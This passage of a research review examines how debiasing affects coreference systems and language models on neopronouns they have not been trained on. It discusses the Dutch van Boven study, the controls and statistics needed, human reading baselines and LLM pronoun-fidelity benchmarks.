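- **The gap was small to begin with.** Going from two points to one counts as 50%, but a difference of one point can easily come from the random elements of training.
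- **The researcher averages the shares.** Suppose one pronoun's gap shrinks from 2 points to 0 while another's stays at 40. The shares are 100% and 0%, which average 50%, yet the total gap has only gone from 42 points to 40, a reduction of about 5%. It is better to average the gaps first and then apply the formula.

Calculating the share of the gap closed for the trained pronouns as well shows how much of the benefit carries over to unseen ones. If debiasing closes 90% of the gap for *xe*, which was in the training data, and 20% for *thon*, which was not, most of what the system learned was specific to *xe*.

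### Controls

A higher score on *thon* after debiasing doesn't prove that the new pronouns in the training data caused it. The invented figures below show how controls can help. The "random strings" are made-up words that replace the pronoun, a different one each time, so they don't form a pronoun set. The "nonsense nouns" are made-up words that clearly don't refer to a person already mentioned, as in "Noa says the blick will be late".

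| System | *he* resolved | *thon* resolved | Random strings resolved | Nonsense nouns wrongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 88% | 48% | 42% | 2% |
| Trained on rewritten texts that keep *he* and *she* | 90% | 53% | 47% | 2% |
| Debiased with *xe* and *ze* | 91% | 61% | 59% | 9% |

The score for *thon* is 13 points higher than in the original system. But five of those points also appear in the system trained on rewritten texts without any new pronouns. These texts have the same name placeholders and neutral nouns as the debiasing data, and the system trained on them for just as long. Only the other eight points can be due to *xe* and *ze*. The share of the gap closed is 25% measured from the original system and 19% measured from the system trained on rewritten texts.

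The Dutch experiment shows why this control matters. After further training on texts with *hen* and *die*, the system's LEA score on *hij* texts rose from 51.3 to 54.6, although the new training texts did not contain *hij*. The gain may have come from adapting to the placeholders and neutral nouns, or just from more training. Either could also raise the score on a held-out pronoun.

The score for the familiar pronoun shows whether the system has improved or worsened in general. In the table, *he* gains three points, so the much larger gain for *thon* isn't just part of an overall improvement.

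The random strings show how much the system relies on position alone. They score almost the same as *thon*, so the system has apparently learned to link nearly any unfamiliar word in a pronoun's position. As a side effect, it now wrongly links 9% of the nonsense nouns to a person. If *thon* had improved and the random strings had not, the system would probably be responding to something about *thon* itself, such as its spelling or its repeated use.

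Brandl and colleagues used a control of this kind in a test where models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing English pronouns with *xe* lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 points. Replacing full stops with exclamation marks changed the results by a similar amount, so the drop is poor evidence of a problem specific to *xe*.

### Counting pronouns instead of sentences

If a researcher tests six held-out pronouns in 1,000 sentences each, the sample size for judging whether debiasing helps with new pronouns in general is six, not 6,000. Adding more sentences makes the score for a tested pronoun such as *thon* more exact, but it gives no information about pronouns outside the test.

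Here is an invented example. Debiasing raises the scores of the six pronouns by 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 15 points.

1. The average gain is 40 ÷ 6 = 6.7 points.
2. The standard deviation, which measures how much the gains differ from one another, is 5.0 points.
3. The standard error of the average is 5.0 ÷ √6 = 2.0 points.
4. For a sample of six, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors to each side of the average, or about 5.2 points.
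5. The interval therefore runs from roughly 1.5 to 11.9 points.

If the researcher treated the 6,000 sentences as independent and the scores were near 50%, the interval would run from about 4.9 to 8.4 points. That is much too narrow, because it leaves out the differences between pronouns.

Even the wider interval describes only the average gain. For a single new pronoun, the same figures give a 95% range of about −7 to 20 points, so its score could fall.

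Both calculations assume that the gains roughly follow a bell curve, which can't be verified with only six values. A cruder check avoids this assumption. If debiasing were as likely to lower a score as to raise it, the chance of all six rising would be 1 in 64. The gain is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The best way to narrow the interval is to add pronouns. If the gains varied as much as before, 12 pronouns would reduce the margin from 5.2 points to about 3.2, and 24 would reduce it to about 2.1. Two sets that share forms, such as *e* and *ey*, add less information than two unrelated sets. Pronouns from the same fold also add less, because their scores come from the same trained system.

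Randomness in training also adds variation. Before debiasing, the Dutch system's scores on *die* had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across five seeds, so a single run could easily show a large gain or loss by chance. The researcher should average each pronoun's scores across seeds before comparing pronouns. A mixed-effects model, which estimates several sources of variation together, can do all this in one analysis.

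No formula corrects for a biased choice of pronouns. If all six look like *he* or *she*, the interval applies at best to other pronouns that look like *he* or *she*.

### How well people do

A system shouldn't have to beat careful human readers, so their results make a sensible ceiling. Callaway, in *From Ey to Ze*, a doctoral thesis from 2022, tested 90 fluent English speakers. A third were genderqueer or nonbinary, a third knew somebody who was, and a third did not. In one task they studied a pronoun set and then filled five gaps in a paragraph with its forms:

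| Pronoun set | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| *she* | 2.5% |
| *it*, for a person | 8.0% |
| *they*, for one person | 10.6% |
| A neopronoun | 25.3% |
| An irregular invented set | 55.3% |

The invented sets, such as *po/na/ki/ep/ud*, had no letters or endings that tied their forms together. Callaway concludes that neopronouns are easier because they follow the patterns of existing English pronouns. People also read unfamiliar pronouns more slowly, taking about 164 milliseconds longer over a neopronoun than over *he* or *she*, and about 300 milliseconds longer over a form from an irregular invented set.

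Getting 75% of neopronouns right isn't good enough for a coreference system. Most of the participants' mistakes were about grammar or memory, and a coreference system doesn't have to remember or produce any forms, so its ceiling should be much higher. Of the participants' 114 wrong answers for neopronouns, 68 were a form from the right set in the wrong grammatical role, and 26 were misremembered forms, such as *zir* for *hir*. Only 13 (about 3% of all the gaps) were a different pronoun. The participants were also younger than average and mostly friendly towards nonbinary people, and a more hostile group might have done worse.

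Vergoossen, Pärnamets and colleagues (2020), in *Are New Gender-Neutral Pronouns Difficult to Process in Reading?*, tracked the eyes of 120 people who read pairs of Swedish sentences with the gender-neutral pronoun *hen* or the gendered *hon* (she) or *han* (he). Readers spent no longer on *hen* itself or on looking back at the noun it referred to, but they took 43 milliseconds longer to read the three words after it, which is 0.86% of the average reading time. They answered comprehension questions equally well with either kind of pronoun.

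Brandl and colleagues describe this as no evidence that *hen* is harder to process, which slightly overstates the result. Jäggi and colleagues more accurately describe a small added difficulty that does not seem to impair comprehension. Brandl and colleagues also gave the same sentences to a Swedish language model, and its perplexity was 1.8 times as high with *hen* as with the gendered pronouns. They see a sharp contrast with human readers, but perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a model can predict a word poorly and still link it to the right person. Brandl and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between the model's perplexity and the readers' eye movements.

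All the Swedish readers already knew *hen*, though two thirds rarely or never came across it in everyday life. The study therefore suggests what is possible with a neopronoun people have heard of, but it can't establish an upper limit for an invented one.

The fairest ceiling for the model's score is the score of the people who check the test items with the new pronouns. If they get 98% right with *he* and 95% with *smeb*, a three-point gap in the model's scores after debiasing would be no worse than theirs.

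### What each outcome would mean

| Result after debiasing | Most likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trained pronouns improve | The system learned those particular words | Whether people can solve the held-out items, and whether training with many more sets helps |
| Among held-out pronouns, only those that resemble trained or familiar ones improve | The system applies what it learned to similar spellings | Shared forms and tokens, and more pronouns that look different |
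| Trained and held-out pronouns improve equally | The system learned something general about new pronouns, or became used to the rewritten texts | The system trained on rewritten texts with *he* and *she*, and false links to ordinary nouns |
| Held-out pronouns already did well before debiasing | There was little or no gap to close, so the test can't show whether debiasing carries over | Earlier exposure, and shortcuts in the test items |
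| Held-out pronouns get worse | The system relies more on the trained forms and treats other new words as ordinary words | Whether *he* got worse too, which would point to general damage |

Real results will often be mixed. For instance, all the held-out pronouns might improve a little and the look-alikes a lot. Separate scores for each pronoun will show this difference, which an average would hide.

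A clear failure counts for more than a success when testing the claim that a method works for every new pronoun. If *thon* does not improve in a sound test, the claim is false, however well *smeb* does. A result with an uncertainty range of −8 to 10 points is not a clear failure, because it is compatible with a useful gain. It shows only that the test was too small. Even a clear failure leaves weaker claims standing, such as that the method helps with most new pronouns, or that it would work with more varied training data.

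No number of successes can prove that debiasing extends to unseen pronouns in general. If debiasing helps with all six regular invented pronouns picked at random, it could still fail for as many as 39% of pronouns of that kind (with 95% confidence). It would take 59 successes without a failure to bring this limit below 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to regular invented pronouns, not to *star*, which already has a meaning, or to an emoji.

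Equal accuracy across pronouns also doesn't show that stereotypes are gone, since an average can hide them. A system might resolve *he* correctly in 95% of sentences about carpenters and 75% of those about nurses, and *she* in 75% and 95%. If the test has as many sentences about carpenters as about nurses for each pronoun, accuracy is 85% for both pronouns.

The German test by Mewes and colleagues produced a similar but milder result. The models' average accuracy was 66.5% for *er* ("he"), 63.2% for *sie* ("she") and 66.7% for the neopronoun *xier*, with no statistically significant difference. Yet when the missing word was an object form, the models' errors leaned towards "him" for hairdressers and chefs and towards "her" for cashiers and stockbrokers. These stereotypes were weak and varied by grammatical form. Mewes and colleagues left neopronouns out of this analysis, so it doesn't show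 whether models associate *xier* with some occupations more than others. To find out, a researcher would have to compare each pronoun's scores for each occupation, before and after debiasing.

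## The Dutch coreference experiment

Van Boven and colleagues debiased a Dutch coreference system with the gender-neutral pronouns *hen* and *die*, then tested it on six neopronouns absent from the debiasing data. The system became almost as good at *hen* and *die* as at *hij* ("he"), but it still failed on nearly half of the neopronouns. It did much better in a follow-up experiment that added the neopronouns to the training texts. The paper's abstract makes it easy to confuse the two results.

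### The corpus, the system and the training

The researchers used SoNaR-1, the largest Dutch corpus with coreference annotations. Its million words come from magazines, Wikipedia, brochures, websites, legal texts, press releases and newsreaders' scripts. Masculine pronouns make up 79.1% of its third-person pronouns. The researchers removed the annotations for anything a text mentions only once, since pronouns rarely refer to such things.

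The coreference system, wl-coref, was originally an English one. It works in two steps:

1. For each word, it looks for an earlier word that refers to the same person or thing, or decides that there is none. For a longer mention such as *their roommate*, only the main word, *roommate*, counts at this stage.
2. It works out where each mention begins and ends.

A pronoun is a single word, so nearly everything depends on the first step.

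The system processes text with a pretrained language model. Van Boven and colleagues tried three, and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa-base did best, with a LEA score of 52.4 on the development texts, compared with 45.5 for the Dutch-only RobBERT. After some tuning, the system scored 55.6 on the test texts. That is 11.6 points above an older rule-based system for Dutch but about 6 points below e2e-Dutch, another neural system, so the experiment did not use the most accurate system available.

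They made a separate copy of the test texts for each of four pronouns: *hij*, *zij* ("she"), *hen* and *die*. In a fifth copy, the held-out test, they replaced the pronouns with sets drawn at random from the six neopronouns. All five copies have the same name placeholders and neutral nouns.

They applied both CDA and delexicalisation in two ways. Training "from scratch" starts with XLM-RoBERTa, which has been pretrained on a good deal of Dutch text but not trained for coreference resolution, and trains it on that task for 20 passes using only the debiasing texts. Continued training starts with the finished coreference system and trains it for ten more passes on the debiasing texts. Developers would prefer continued training if it works, because it takes less computation and they can apply it to a system they already have.

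### Scores before and after debiasing

These are the pronoun scores, averaged over five seeds.

| System | *hij* | *zij* | *hen* | *die* | Six held-out neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.36 | 86.65 | 75.85 | 57.49 | 46.68 |
| CDA, from scratch | 86.88 | 89.08 | 88.02 | 89.37 | 51.72 |
| CDA, continued | 90.52 | 90.60 | 90.16 | 89.60 | 53.37 |
| Delexicalisation, from scratch | 76.50 | 82.79 | 71.55 | 61.89 | 48.03 |
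| Delexicalisation, continued | 89.29 | 88.76 | 72.91 | 57.17 | 49.56 |

The original system did nearly as well on *zij* as on *hij*, even though feminine pronouns are much rarer in the corpus. That surprised van Boven and colleagues, because earlier studies had found English systems better at masculine pronouns. They point out that *zij* also means "they" in Dutch. The corpus has 250 cases of the singular and 481 of the plural, and the plural cases may have helped the system recognize the word as a pronoun.

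Continued CDA worked very well for the pronouns in its training data. The score for *die* rose by 32 points and the score for *hen* by 14, and both ended less than a point behind *hij*. On the held-out neopronouns, the same system gained 6.69 points but remained 37 points behind *hij*. Delexicalisation scored at most 49.56 on the neopronouns, and continued delexicalisation made the system slightly worse at *hen*.

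The share of the gap closed, measured against *hij* in the same system, makes the contrast plain:

| System | Share closed, *hen* | Share closed, *die* | Share closed, held-out | Change in *hij* | Change in held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA, from scratch | 109% | 108% | 16% | −1.48 | +5.04 |
| CDA, continued | 97% | 97% | 11% | +2.16 | +6.69 |
| Delexicalisation, from scratch | 60% | 53% | 32% | −11.86 | +1.35 |
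| Delexicalisation, continued | −31% | −4% | 5% | +0.93 | +2.88 |

For continued CDA, the calculation for the held-out set is 1 − (90.52 − 53.37) ÷ (88.36 − 46.68) = 1 − 37.15 ÷ 41.68, or about 11%. The 32% for delexicalisation from scratch comes almost entirely from the system getting worse at *hij*, since its held-out score rose by little more than a point. CDA from scratch has the same problem to a lesser degree, so its 16% is no reason to prefer it to continued training.

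### Whether the small gain is carry-over

Van Boven and colleagues conclude that neither method improves performance on unseen pronouns. Taken literally, this is a little too strong for CDA. Its gain has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 11 points if the runs before and after continued training are treated as independent, so random variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation. The pronoun *zhij* can't account for the whole gain either. It started at about 85%, so if the test uses the six pronouns equally often, a perfect score on it would add only 2.6 points to the average.

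But a real gain on new pronouns need not come from learning about new pronouns. The LEA scores point to another cause. Here are the changes after continued CDA:

| Test texts | LEA before | LEA after | Change in LEA | Change in pronoun score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hij* | 51.29 | 54.57 | +3.28 | +2.16 |
| *zij* | 50.77 | 54.48 | +3.71 | +3.95 |
| *hen* | 49.14 | 54.50 | +5.36 | +14.31 |
| *die* | 48.36 | 54.36 | +6.00 | +32.11 |
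| Held-out neopronouns | 48.12 | 51.57 | +3.45 | +6.69 |

The LEA scores for the held-out set do not by themselves show that debiasing worked. The score rose by 3.45 points, passing the original system's score on *hij*. But LEA rose by almost as much on the *hij* texts, even though the debiasing data contained no *hij*. With continued delexicalisation, LEA on the *hen* texts rose by 1.37 points while the share of *hen* pronouns resolved fell by 2.94.

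The likeliest explanation is that the system got used to the placeholders and neutral nouns in the rewritten texts. General improvement from longer training would also raise the scores, but it should help on ordinary text too. There the LEA score fell slightly, from 55.57 to 55.17. (The paper gives the drop as 0.58, which does not match its own scores.)

It is hard to tell how much of the 6.69 points this accounts for. Subtracting the gain on *hij* leaves 4.5 points, and subtracting the gain on *zij* leaves 2.7. Even these remainders may overstate the carry-over, because a system that already resolves 88% of *hij* pronouns has much less room to improve on them. Continued CDA removed 19% of the errors on *hij*, 30% of those on *zij* and only 13% of those on the held-out neopronouns. By that measure, the held-out pronouns benefited less than the familiar ones, so their gain need not include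 any carry-over.

Continued delexicalisation is a rough comparison, since it trained the system for just as long without showing it any new pronoun. It raised the held-out score by 2.88 points, so the real forms *hen* and *die* may have contributed the other 3.8. With only five runs of each system, a difference of that size could be chance. Van Boven and colleagues did not train the proper control, a system that gets ten more passes through rewritten texts with *hij* and *zij* left in.

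They also did not count false links to ordinary nouns. LEA precision, which falls when a system makes wrong links, went from 52.83 to 53.01 on the held-out texts after continued CDA, while recall rose from 44.37 to 50.22. So the system did not start linking words indiscriminately, but a few new false links might not show up in a score that covers whole documents.

### *Hij* and *zij* as accidental held-out pronouns

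When the system was trained from scratch with CDA, its coreference training data contained no *hij* and included *zij* only as a plural. The system still resolved more than 86% of the instances of each pronoun.

By one common definition, *hij* was just as unseen as *dee*, since neither occurred in the task training or the debiasing data. Van Boven and colleagues tested the same system on both in the same rewritten documents, and it scored 35 points higher on *hij* than on the neopronouns. It is hard to see what besides pretraining could explain the difference. If they had held out only *hij*, they would have found nearly perfect carry-over.

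Delexicalisation from scratch replaced every singular third-person pronoun in the coreference training with tags. The resulting system resolved 76.50% of *hij* pronouns, ten points less than the system trained on *hen* and *die*. Training on real pronouns seems to have prepared the system for *hij* better than training on tags did.

### Adding the neopronouns to the debiasing data

Van Boven and colleagues also tested how little text continued CDA needs, first with *hen* and *die*. For each size below the full set, they used one seed and five random selections of documents. Half of the documents in each selection used *hen* and half used *die*.

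| Debiasing documents | *hij* | *hen* | *die* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.19 | 78.79 | 65.77 |
| 7 | 91.36 | 85.12 | 78.44 |
| 15 | 91.40 | 85.09 | 79.48 |
| 30 | 92.02 | 87.32 | 83.65 |
| 62 | 92.41 | 88.64 | 85.42 |
| 625 | 90.76 | 89.94 | 89.67 |

Seven documents, three or four for each pronoun, raised the score for *die* by almost 13 points. They also raised the score for *hij* by 3 points, although *hij* appears in none of them, which fits the idea that the system quickly adapts to the placeholders. The starting score for *die* was 65.77 in this run, eight points above the average of the five runs in the main experiment, which shows how much the scores depend on the seed.

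They then debiased the original system separately for each of the six neopronouns, using texts containing that pronoun, and tested it on the same pronoun. The average score across the six was 49.7% before debiasing, 67.3% after three documents and 84.5% after fifteen. Three documents containing the tested pronoun therefore raised the score more than 625 documents with *hen* and *die*, which had raised the held-out score by less than seven points.

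The averages hide large differences. Before debiasing, the score was 84.55% for *zhij* and 35.66% for *zem*. As the researchers added more documents, the scores for *zhij*, *dij* and *nij* levelled off, while *zem* kept improving. Results with three documents also varied a good deal depending on which documents were selected, because some are longer and contain more pronouns than others.

Van Boven and colleagues thought neopronouns might need more text than *hen* and *die* because they are new words, or less because they have no older use to cause confusion. The two effects seem to roughly cancel out. With fifteen documents per pronoun, *hen* reached 87.32%, *die* 83.65% and the neopronouns 84.5% on average, although the neopronouns had started much lower.

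Spelling could also explain why the words with more tokens tended to need fewer documents, since four of the six end in *-ij* like *hij* and *zij*.

### Carry-over and quick adaptation

The abstract describes how well CDA works with few documents and then adds, "This efficacy extends to previously unseen neopronouns". This sentence refers to the follow-up, where the researchers added each previously unseen neopronoun to the debiasing data. A reader could mistake it for a claim that debiasing with *hen* and *die* also helps with *dee*.

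The experiment found strong evidence of quick adaptation, in which a system learns a new pronoun from a few texts that contain it. It found at best weak evidence of carry-over, in which debiasing with some pronouns improves a system's handling of others that don't appear in the debiasing texts.

Van Boven and colleagues regard quick adaptation as a workable way to handle new pronouns, and say the follow-up shows that "future-proof" debiasing is feasible. There is a good practical case for this, because a program can produce the fifteen documents from an existing corpus without new annotation, and training on them takes little computing time. A developer could check a public list of pronouns every few months and update the system for any new set. For a pronoun with a few hundred users, that would be a great improvement on present practice.

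This approach still requires someone to know the pronoun first. Most of the pronoun sets that people typed into the Gender Census came from one respondent each, and few of those will ever be on a developer's list. The system can't report the pronouns it missed, because it processes an unrecognised pronoun like any other word. Even pronouns that do get onto the list are handled only after a delay, and every page processed in the meantime has to be processed again.

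This is in some tension with the researchers' reasons for running the held-out test. They wanted systems that "correctly process these pronouns or can easily adapt", and objected to methods that need another round of debiasing whenever a pronoun becomes popular. But quick adaptation is also a round of debiasing, only a shorter one. They also hope that language technology can help new pronouns spread by handling them early, while only a few pioneers use them, which is when a pronoun is least likely to be on anyone's list.

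The follow-up also did not test the situation a developer would face, because it used a separate copy of the system for each neopronoun. Nobody knows whether a single system could learn forty sets in succession, or whether learning the fortieth would make it worse at the first. The main experiment is somewhat encouraging, since one system learned *hen* and *die* together and remained good at *hij*. Quick adaptation looks like a sensible maintenance routine for pronouns with an established group of users, but it does not help people whose pronouns the developer has never heard of.

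### How far the result reaches

The choice of training pronouns probably limits the result more than anything else. The researchers used only two sets, which overlap because both have *hen* as the object form. More importantly, every form in them is an existing Dutch word. The debiasing data taught the system new uses for familiar words but contained no unfamiliar word used as a pronoun, which is what the system faced in the held-out test. The low score is therefore evidence against debiasing with two sets of repurposed words, but much weaker evidence about CDA with dozens of newly coined sets.

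The six held-out sets amount to somewhat fewer than six independent pronouns, because *dee* and *dij* share forms. Four of the sets are also spelled so much like *hij* that the average may overstate performance on forms like *zem*. Van Boven and colleagues report only that average for the debiased systems, so we can't tell whether the gain was spread evenly or came mostly from the pronouns that resemble *hij*.

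They list the use of a single model as a limitation and expect languages such as French and Italian to be harder, because gender affects more of the grammar there. Scores on rewritten texts may also not hold for what nonbinary people write about themselves. XLM-RoBERTa-base is also a small model by today's standards. In *Do They Understand Them?*, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet exceeded 95% accuracy on nearly all neopronouns, though the tasks differed from finding mentions in a long document. A stronger language model might improve carry-over to unseen pronouns in a coreference system, but this has not been tested.

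### Later work and what a replication could use

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the held-out test or a version with more training pronouns. Jacobs and Grobol cite the Dutch study and suggest that their own probabilistic model could generate sentences for testing how experience during fine-tuning affects language models, but they have not run such a test. Gautam and colleagues' English results support the Dutch finding that dedicated coreference systems struggle with neopronouns, but their work involved no debiasing.

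The newest Dutch benchmark in this area, *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), measures stereotypes, so it can't show whether a model that has learned *hen* also understands *dee*. It has 42,906 pairs of sentences. *WinoQueer-NL* asked 43 queer Dutch people which of 171 stereotypes were relevant in the Netherlands; the coreference study did not involve queer people in this way. For transgender identities, some models preferred the stereotyped sentence up to 97% of the time.

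A replication could start from the code that Van Boven and colleagues published and the debiased version of the system that jgvb99 posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in *wl-coref-gender-neutral*. It could also extend the follow-up without a new training method or corpus. The follow-up produced systems debiased with one neopronoun each, but the researchers tested each system only on its own pronoun. Testing every system on the other five would give 30 measurements of carry-over, 28 of them between sets with no form in common. If a system debiased with *dee* did better on *zem* than one trained on the same rewritten documents with *hij*, that would be the first clear sign that learning one new pronoun helps with another.

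## What tests of large language models add

Most research on neopronouns in large language models tests the models as their developers released them. It therefore gives only indirect evidence on whether debiasing extends to unseen pronouns, which van Boven and colleagues tested directly in Dutch by debiasing a model with some pronouns and measuring its scores on others. Tests of released models show how much worse general-purpose models still handle *xe* than *he*, and what they can do with a rare pronoun when the prompt supplies it. If a chatbot can use any pronoun that a user gives it, there is less need for debiasing in that setting.

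### Pronouns declared in the prompt

The 2023 test by Hossain and colleagues used models that are now obsolete, but later studies still use its design. Each of its 3.8 million items states a person's pronouns and then gives a sentence with a pronoun missing, as in the Aamari example. When models had to choose among eleven pronouns, their accuracy averaged 75.9% for *he* and *she*, 34.2% for *they* and 7.7% for the eight neopronoun sets. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. On average, the models did slightly worse than that on neopronouns because they tended to choose familiar pronouns even when others had been declared.

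In some prompts, Hossain and colleagues included solved examples that used pronouns other than the one being tested. With 20 such examples, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on neopronouns rose from 16.5% to 64.7%, so the improvement is a kind of carry-over from the pronouns in the examples to one that was not in them.

The model probably carried over a rule about the task, which was to fill the gap with a form from the declaration. That rule works for any pronoun, including a newly coined one, and is useful in a chatbot whose user has stated their pronouns. It doesn't help a search engine with a page that uses *xe* without explaining it. Even with 20 examples, the model got more than a third of the items wrong, and the gains had levelled off by then.

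*Do They Understand Them?* repeats the test with five models as they stood in July 2025. The neopronoun columns below are averages of its scores for the eight sets.

| Model | *he*, no examples | *he*, with examples | Neopronouns, no examples | Neopronouns, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 93.3% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 86.4% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 80.3% | 73.9% | 94.3% |
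| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 76.3% | 61.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 89.1% |

Without examples, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet scored above 92% on all eight sets, and neither did worse on neopronouns than on *he*. Debiasing would therefore have no gap to close in these two models on this task.

All eight pronoun sets are on the list that Hossain and colleagues published in 2023 with their test sentences. The newer models may have seen *xe* far more often than their predecessors did, or may even have seen the test, so their results do not show that they could handle a pronoun they had never seen.

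Copying could also explain the scores, because the declaration in the prompt lists all five forms, including the answer. A model that picked one of them at random would be right 20% of the time for *xe* and 36% of the time for *thon*, where *thon* is both subject and object and *thons* is both possessives. A model could do better just by learning the order in which people list their pronouns, with the subject form first and the reflexive last. Such a model could fill the gap correctly with the invented pronoun *smeb* but still treat *smeb* as a typing error in a text without a declaration.

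The paper lists "novel invented forms" among the pronouns that leading models still get wrong, but it reports no test of an invented form. It also lists *xe*, although GPT-4o scored 96.1% on *xe* and Claude scored 100%. The paper doesn't specify which pronouns its solved examples contained, so the rise in Qwen2.5's neopronoun score from 73.9% to 94.3% can't count as carry-over in the way that LLaMA-7B's improvement can.

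Claude's lower score on *he* may have more to do with names than with pronouns. In another task from the same paper, Claude had to pick a person's likely gender from sentences that paired a name with a *he* form. It answered "male" 98.5% of the time when the name was typically male, but only 41.7% of the time when the name was typically female. If names have the same effect when Claude fills gaps, they would lower its score on *he* more than on *xe*, which doesn't clash with any particular name.

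DeepSeek-V3 scored 21.0% on *he*, but it must know the word, because in the task about gender it gave the expected answer for 96.2% of the sentences with *he* forms. The paper suggests that DeepSeek's training data may have contained too little English, but a model with that problem would be unlikely to score 70.0% on *thon* and only 21.0% on *he*. It is more likely that the model answered in the wrong format, perhaps writing a whole sentence or several pronouns where the scoring expected a single word. With solved examples, which show what an answer should look like, its score on *he* rose to 77.9%. Its score on neopronouns rose from 30.7% to 89.1%, probably for the same reason, so this increase is poor evidence that the model learned anything about neopronouns.

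The task about gender is closer to a test with an unfamiliar pronoun, because it includes no declaration. The model receives "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and chooses between male, female and non-binary. GPT-4o gave the expected answer, non-binary, for 99.9% of the neopronoun sentences, and Claude did so for 98.7%. However, a model could score 100% without linking *xe* to Alex, by answering "non-binary" whenever the text contained neither *he* nor *she*. The expected answer is also doubtful because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, someone who uses a neopronoun is not necessarily non-binary.

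### Questions about people who use neopronouns

If a model understands a text with *xe* in it, it should be able to answer questions about the people involved. Bunzeck and Zarrieß tested this with SlayQA, which they made from Social IQa's multiple-choice questions about everyday situations:

1. From 35,364 questions, they kept the 1,985 in which a coreference program found at least two people with names and other mentions.
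2. They removed the questions that contained no *he* or *she* forms, which left 1,388.
3. They replaced the *he* and *she* forms with forms from randomly chosen neopronoun sets and left *they* alone.

One of the resulting texts is "Sydney caught xyr son Austin smoking pot when xe told em not to." The question is what will happen to Sydney, and the model can choose "angry xyr kid did this", "will be grounded" or "give em xyr pot". Social IQa counts the first answer as correct.

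Bunzeck and Zarrieß ran five small models on these questions and on the same questions with the original pronouns:

| Model | Original pronouns | Neopronouns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.40% | 44.16% | −2.24 |
| RedPajama, chat version | 43.95% | 41.93% | −2.02 |
| RedPajama, base version | 43.30% | 40.99% | −2.31 |
| OLMo-1B | 42.87% | 42.21% | −0.66 |
| RedPajama, instruction version | 41.35% | 40.78% | −0.57 |

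They conclude that the models struggle more with neopronouns, while allowing that the small differences between models could be noise. The evidence for even a small drop is weak. Llama's drop of 2.24 points amounts to 31 questions. Answers will have changed in both directions, and if more than about 250 changed in total, chance could easily produce a net difference of 31. All five models did worse with neopronouns, but their results aren't independent, because the models answered the same questions and three of them are versions of one model. If the results were independent, all five would be worse by chance once in 32 times.

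Low scores also make it hard to judge how large a real effect is. Guessing among three answers is right 33.3% of the time, so Llama started only 13.1 points above chance. It lost 2.2 of those points, about a sixth. A model that started at 93% and lost a sixth of its lead over chance would drop by ten points. The small differences in the table are therefore no reason to think that neopronouns barely reduce accuracy.

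Part of the drop could come from the scoring. A program joined each answer to the text and question and picked the version with the lowest perplexity. Replacing *her* with *xyr* makes two of the answers about Sydney less predictable but doesn't change the wording of "will be grounded". This pushes the choice towards "will be grounded" even if the model has understood the situation. Bunzeck and Zarrieß also found that many "correct" answers in Social IQa were confusing or close to nonsense, and that some questions switch between *he* and *they* for the same person. Replacing *he* with *xe* but leaving *they* makes those questions even harder to follow.

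The researchers did not expect larger models to do much better, since even the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored only 53.7% on Social IQa without training on it. But other researchers' best model trained on Social IQa reached 84.3%. Training a model on the original questions before testing it on SlayQA would leave far more room to detect a drop in its score.

### Copying a pronoun or keeping track of a person

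When only one person has a pronoun, a model can get the right answer by repeating the last pronoun it read. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024), Gautam, Bingert and colleagues made this shortcut fail. They studied pronoun fidelity, which means reusing the pronoun already given for a person even when the text mentions other people in between. Their dataset, RUFF, contains over five million short texts such as this one:

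- **Introduction:** The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full.
- **Distractor:** The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early.
- **Task:** The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns.

The answer is *her*. A text can have zero to five distractor sentences, all about one other person. The model chooses among *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe* forms, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Two people who filled the gaps in 600 texts were each right 99.8% of the time.

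Without distractors, many of the 37 models did well, and the best reached 95%. Size made a large difference for *xe*. Every OPT and Pythia model with fewer than 2.7 billion parameters scored below chance on it, while a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 96%. Gautam and colleagues consider whether models begin to generalise to new pronouns at around 6.7 billion parameters, but they warn that the jump could be an artefact of measuring accuracy. If the probability of *xe* rises gradually with size, accuracy will stay near zero until *xe* becomes more probable than *he*, then rise sharply. *Xe* was also not a new word to these models, and the introduction always contained the exact form that filled the gap.

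Adding one distractor sentence lowered accuracy by 34 points on average. With five distractors, the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters) was right only 37% of the time, while MosaicBERT, a far smaller model that reads the words on both sides of a gap, was right 87% of the time. As the number of distractors grew, models that read only from left to right repeated the distractors' pronoun in a larger share of their errors. A good score without distractors is therefore weak evidence that a model can track which pronoun belongs to which person.

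A model could also score 100% on RUFF by repeating the first pronoun in the text, because the correct pronoun always comes first. Gautam and colleagues point this out and advise against training on the dataset or using it for examples in prompts. Putting the taxpayer's sentence first in half of the texts would remove this shortcut.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* looks inside ten models for the causes of these errors. The researchers moved parts of a model's internal activity from one text to another and checked whether its choice of pronoun changed accordingly. They found signs of three mechanisms:

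- **Binding:** the model stores the technician together with the pronoun that the text gave for the technician.
- **Recency:** the model repeats the latest pronoun.
- **Stereotype:** the model picks the pronoun that it associates with technicians.

A combination of recency, stereotype and binding closely reproduced the models' pronoun probabilities, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.995 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Recency and stereotype accounted for most of the match. Leaving out binding, the only mechanism that tracks the person, made little difference and sometimes improved the match. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, switching off a single attention head (a component that passes information between words) raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 test texts. That head had apparently been copying the latest pronoun while other parts of the model had identified the correct one.

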